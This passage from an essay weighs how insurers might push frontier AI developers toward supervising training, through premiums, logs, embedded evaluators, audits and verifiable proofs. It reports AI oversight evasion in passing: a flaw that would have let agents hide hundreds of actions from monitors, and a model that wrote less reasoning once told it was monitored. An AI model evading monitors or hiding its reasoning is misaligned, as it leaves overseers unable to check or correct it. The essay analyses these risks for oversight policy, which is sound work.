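Suppose thorough supervision costs a developer an extra $20 million a year and its insurer offers the usual maximum discount of 25%. The discount covers that cost only if the premium is at least $80 million a year ($20 million ÷ 0.25).

OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is the largest known for a frontier developer's AI risks. A premium of $80 million would be 27% of that limit. If half the premium went to claims, as in cyber insurance, the insurer would expect to pay out the full $300 million every seven or eight years. A developer with that much risk would do better to set the money aside itself.

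The actual premium is not public. The retailer in the Californian filing paid about 0.5% of its $1 million limit. The table applies that rate, and one ten times higher, to a $300 million policy.

| Premium as a share of the limit | Yearly premium | 25% discount | Share of the $20 million covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.5 million | $375,000 | 2% |
| 5% | $15 million | $3.75 million | 19% |
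| 27% | $80 million | $20 million | 100% |

At a rate of 5%, the developer would need a $1.6 billion policy before the discount paid for the supervision.

Supervision might well be worth its cost, unlike the firewall in the earlier example, which cost the firm and insurer more than it saved them. If supervision costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an average of $50 million in harm a year. But an insurer with a $300 million limit saves only $1.5 million of that, and can't offer a larger discount without losing money. The rest of the benefit goes to the developer, if it would have to pay the damages, and to the people who would have been harmed.

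The grader rule is different because it costs so little to follow. Redwood Research estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most faulty training tasks. At an assumed $10,000 a week, that is $20,000, which a 25% discount covers once the premium reaches $80,000. Developers didn't make these mistakes to save $20,000, so a discount would probably change little. An outside insurer might help by asking for the results of the check before agreeing to provide cover.

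A minimum requirement is therefore more suitable than a discount, since the check costs almost nothing and is likely to help. The insurer should require the check itself rather than a perfect record, which would exclude at least two leading developers. The requirement would have a limited effect. Redwood Research's reviewer warned against focusing too much on this one rule, because training on older models' text may damage monitorability more than a small grading error does.

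Insurers would find it harder to require the expensive parts of supervision, because a developer that accepts them may fall behind its rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, relays OpenAI's account that its pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Insurers could make its rules conditions of cover, and if all of them did, a developer could not escape the rules by switching insurer.

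### Keeping the training logs

Since an insurer can't watch the training, it could ask for records to examine later. The most useful record for the grader rule would be a copy of everything each grader received, along with the score it gave. Storage is cheap, since ten trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of its agents' activity in write-once storage. This would prevent a developer from changing the record after an accident, but not from leaving things out of it, because the developer's own software writes the log. Omissions could also happen by mistake. If the software logs each attempt before a faulty program adds the reasoning to it, the record will not show that the grader saw the reasoning.

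A model trained in 2026 might cause a loss in 2028, and by then newer models may have learned from its output. An insurer would want the developer to keep the logs for as long as any of those models is in use. OpenAI described its guidelines as early ones that it expects to change, and they cover only reinforcement learning. Their recommendations also don't show that a developer has kept complete logs of every past run.

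### Evaluators inside the company

The most direct substitute is to send an outside researcher into the company. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An insurer is unlikely to have learned about that weakness from a form, because OpenAI presumably didn't know about it.

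The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave the company the right to remove sensitive information. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a longer programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) sets out the terms. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Among the claims they will test are that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. They will have access to training data and records of changes made during training, so they could come across a grader that reads reasoning, although the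 published terms do not specifically mention that rule. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

Deceiving an evaluator is harder than giving false answers on a form, but the developer decides what the evaluator can see. Apollo may not publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. That explanation would be very useful to an underwriter, who could charge more for an unexplained gap.

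In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The newsletter argues that the November terms fall well short, because the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. It also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an insurer would most want to know. Three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Even so, these first projects are far more detailed than anything a cyber insurer gets from a typical client.

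An insurer could ask for an evaluator's full report under a confidentiality agreement. It should then find out who pays the evaluator and what other business the evaluator has with the developer, since an evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient.

### Independent audits

OpenAI now has more procedures that an auditor could check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The guidelines in its September statement also call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for staff to record any dissent before a run.

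An auditor could fairly easily confirm that the reviews took place and that the right people signed them. This would show that the company has a procedure for supervision, but not whether the graders saw the model's reasoning, unless the auditor also sampled the graders' inputs. Anthropic's 8% error could easily have occurred with every signature in place. The developer also prepares the documents, so an auditor who never looks at the training software must trust that the developer is honest and has noticed its own mistakes.

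Audits have had political support since the autumn. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the White House accord of 29 September was voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, but an agreement with researchers to study particular questions is narrower than an audit of whether the company follows its rules. Illinois, through SB 315, and California, with a registry of auditors, have also turned to independent auditing. For an underwriter, the value of these schemes depends on whether the auditor must examine the training software or only the written policies.

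### Technical proofs about a training run

In principle, a developer could prove what it did during training without letting outsiders watch. One design uses digital fingerprints, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the file they come from:

1. Before training, the developer gives an outsider the fingerprint of its grader software. During training it adds fingerprints of the data and of each saved version of the model.
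2. Afterwards, the outsider picks a few stretches of the training at random, and the developer supplies the files for them.
3. The outsider checks the files against the fingerprints, repeats those stretches, and sees whether the result matches the next saved version.

A match would show that the declared software and data produced the model over those stretches, so a developer could not swap in a cleaner grader after an accident. It would not show that the software was free of mistakes. If an error in a grader's code exposed the reasoning, the match would confirm only that the developer had run that code, and somebody would still have to read or test it to find the error. The developer could also do extra training without declaring it, which the outsider would notice only if the fingerprints had to form an unbroken chain up to the released model.

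Such proofs are still being researched, and no frontier developer seems to have given an insurer one. Repeating even a small part of a frontier run takes a lot of computing power, and large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly.

OpenAI recently published a simpler measure, figures on how well its successive models predict text, which it hoped would give the industry a common way to track progress. InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledged that they are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders couldn't verify compliance with the grader rule either, because the code that would show it belongs to the company claiming to comply.

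### Where the comparison with cyber insurance fails

Cyber insurers can spread their losses over thousands of clients, but an insurer of frontier AI developers would have about ten clients at most, and their risks may be linked. OpenAI and Anthropic independently made the same grading mistake, which suggests that developers with similar methods will have similar accidents. But with so few clients, an underwriter could know each one personally and negotiate separate conditions with each. The work would be closer to insuring nuclear plants than to selling cyber cover to small firms.

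Supervision also differs from MFA because the danger comes from the model being supervised, which can change its behaviour when it is watched. MFA keeps out a thief equally well whether or not the thief knows about it. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model in some cases wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Criminals also adapt to defences, but a cyber insurer usually has months or years of claims before that happens. A model can adapt to its graders within a single training run, before the insurer has any data.

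A firm without MFA can switch it on between receiving a quotation and starting the policy, but a developer can't supervise a training run that has already finished unless it trains the model again. A discount at renewal would therefore reward or punish decisions that the developer can no longer change. To influence supervision, an insurer would need to set its conditions before a run begins. OpenAI has proposed that developers should complete their safety documents before continuing a run, and an insurer could set conditions at that point if it could read the documents.

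The largest losses could also exceed anything an insurer would cover. thezvi's post on Astra 6.1 suggests that some damage from training would be acceptable if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but that this reasoning does not extend to unlimited damage. Insurance likewise covers only limited damage, since an insurer pays no more than the policy limit however large the accident.
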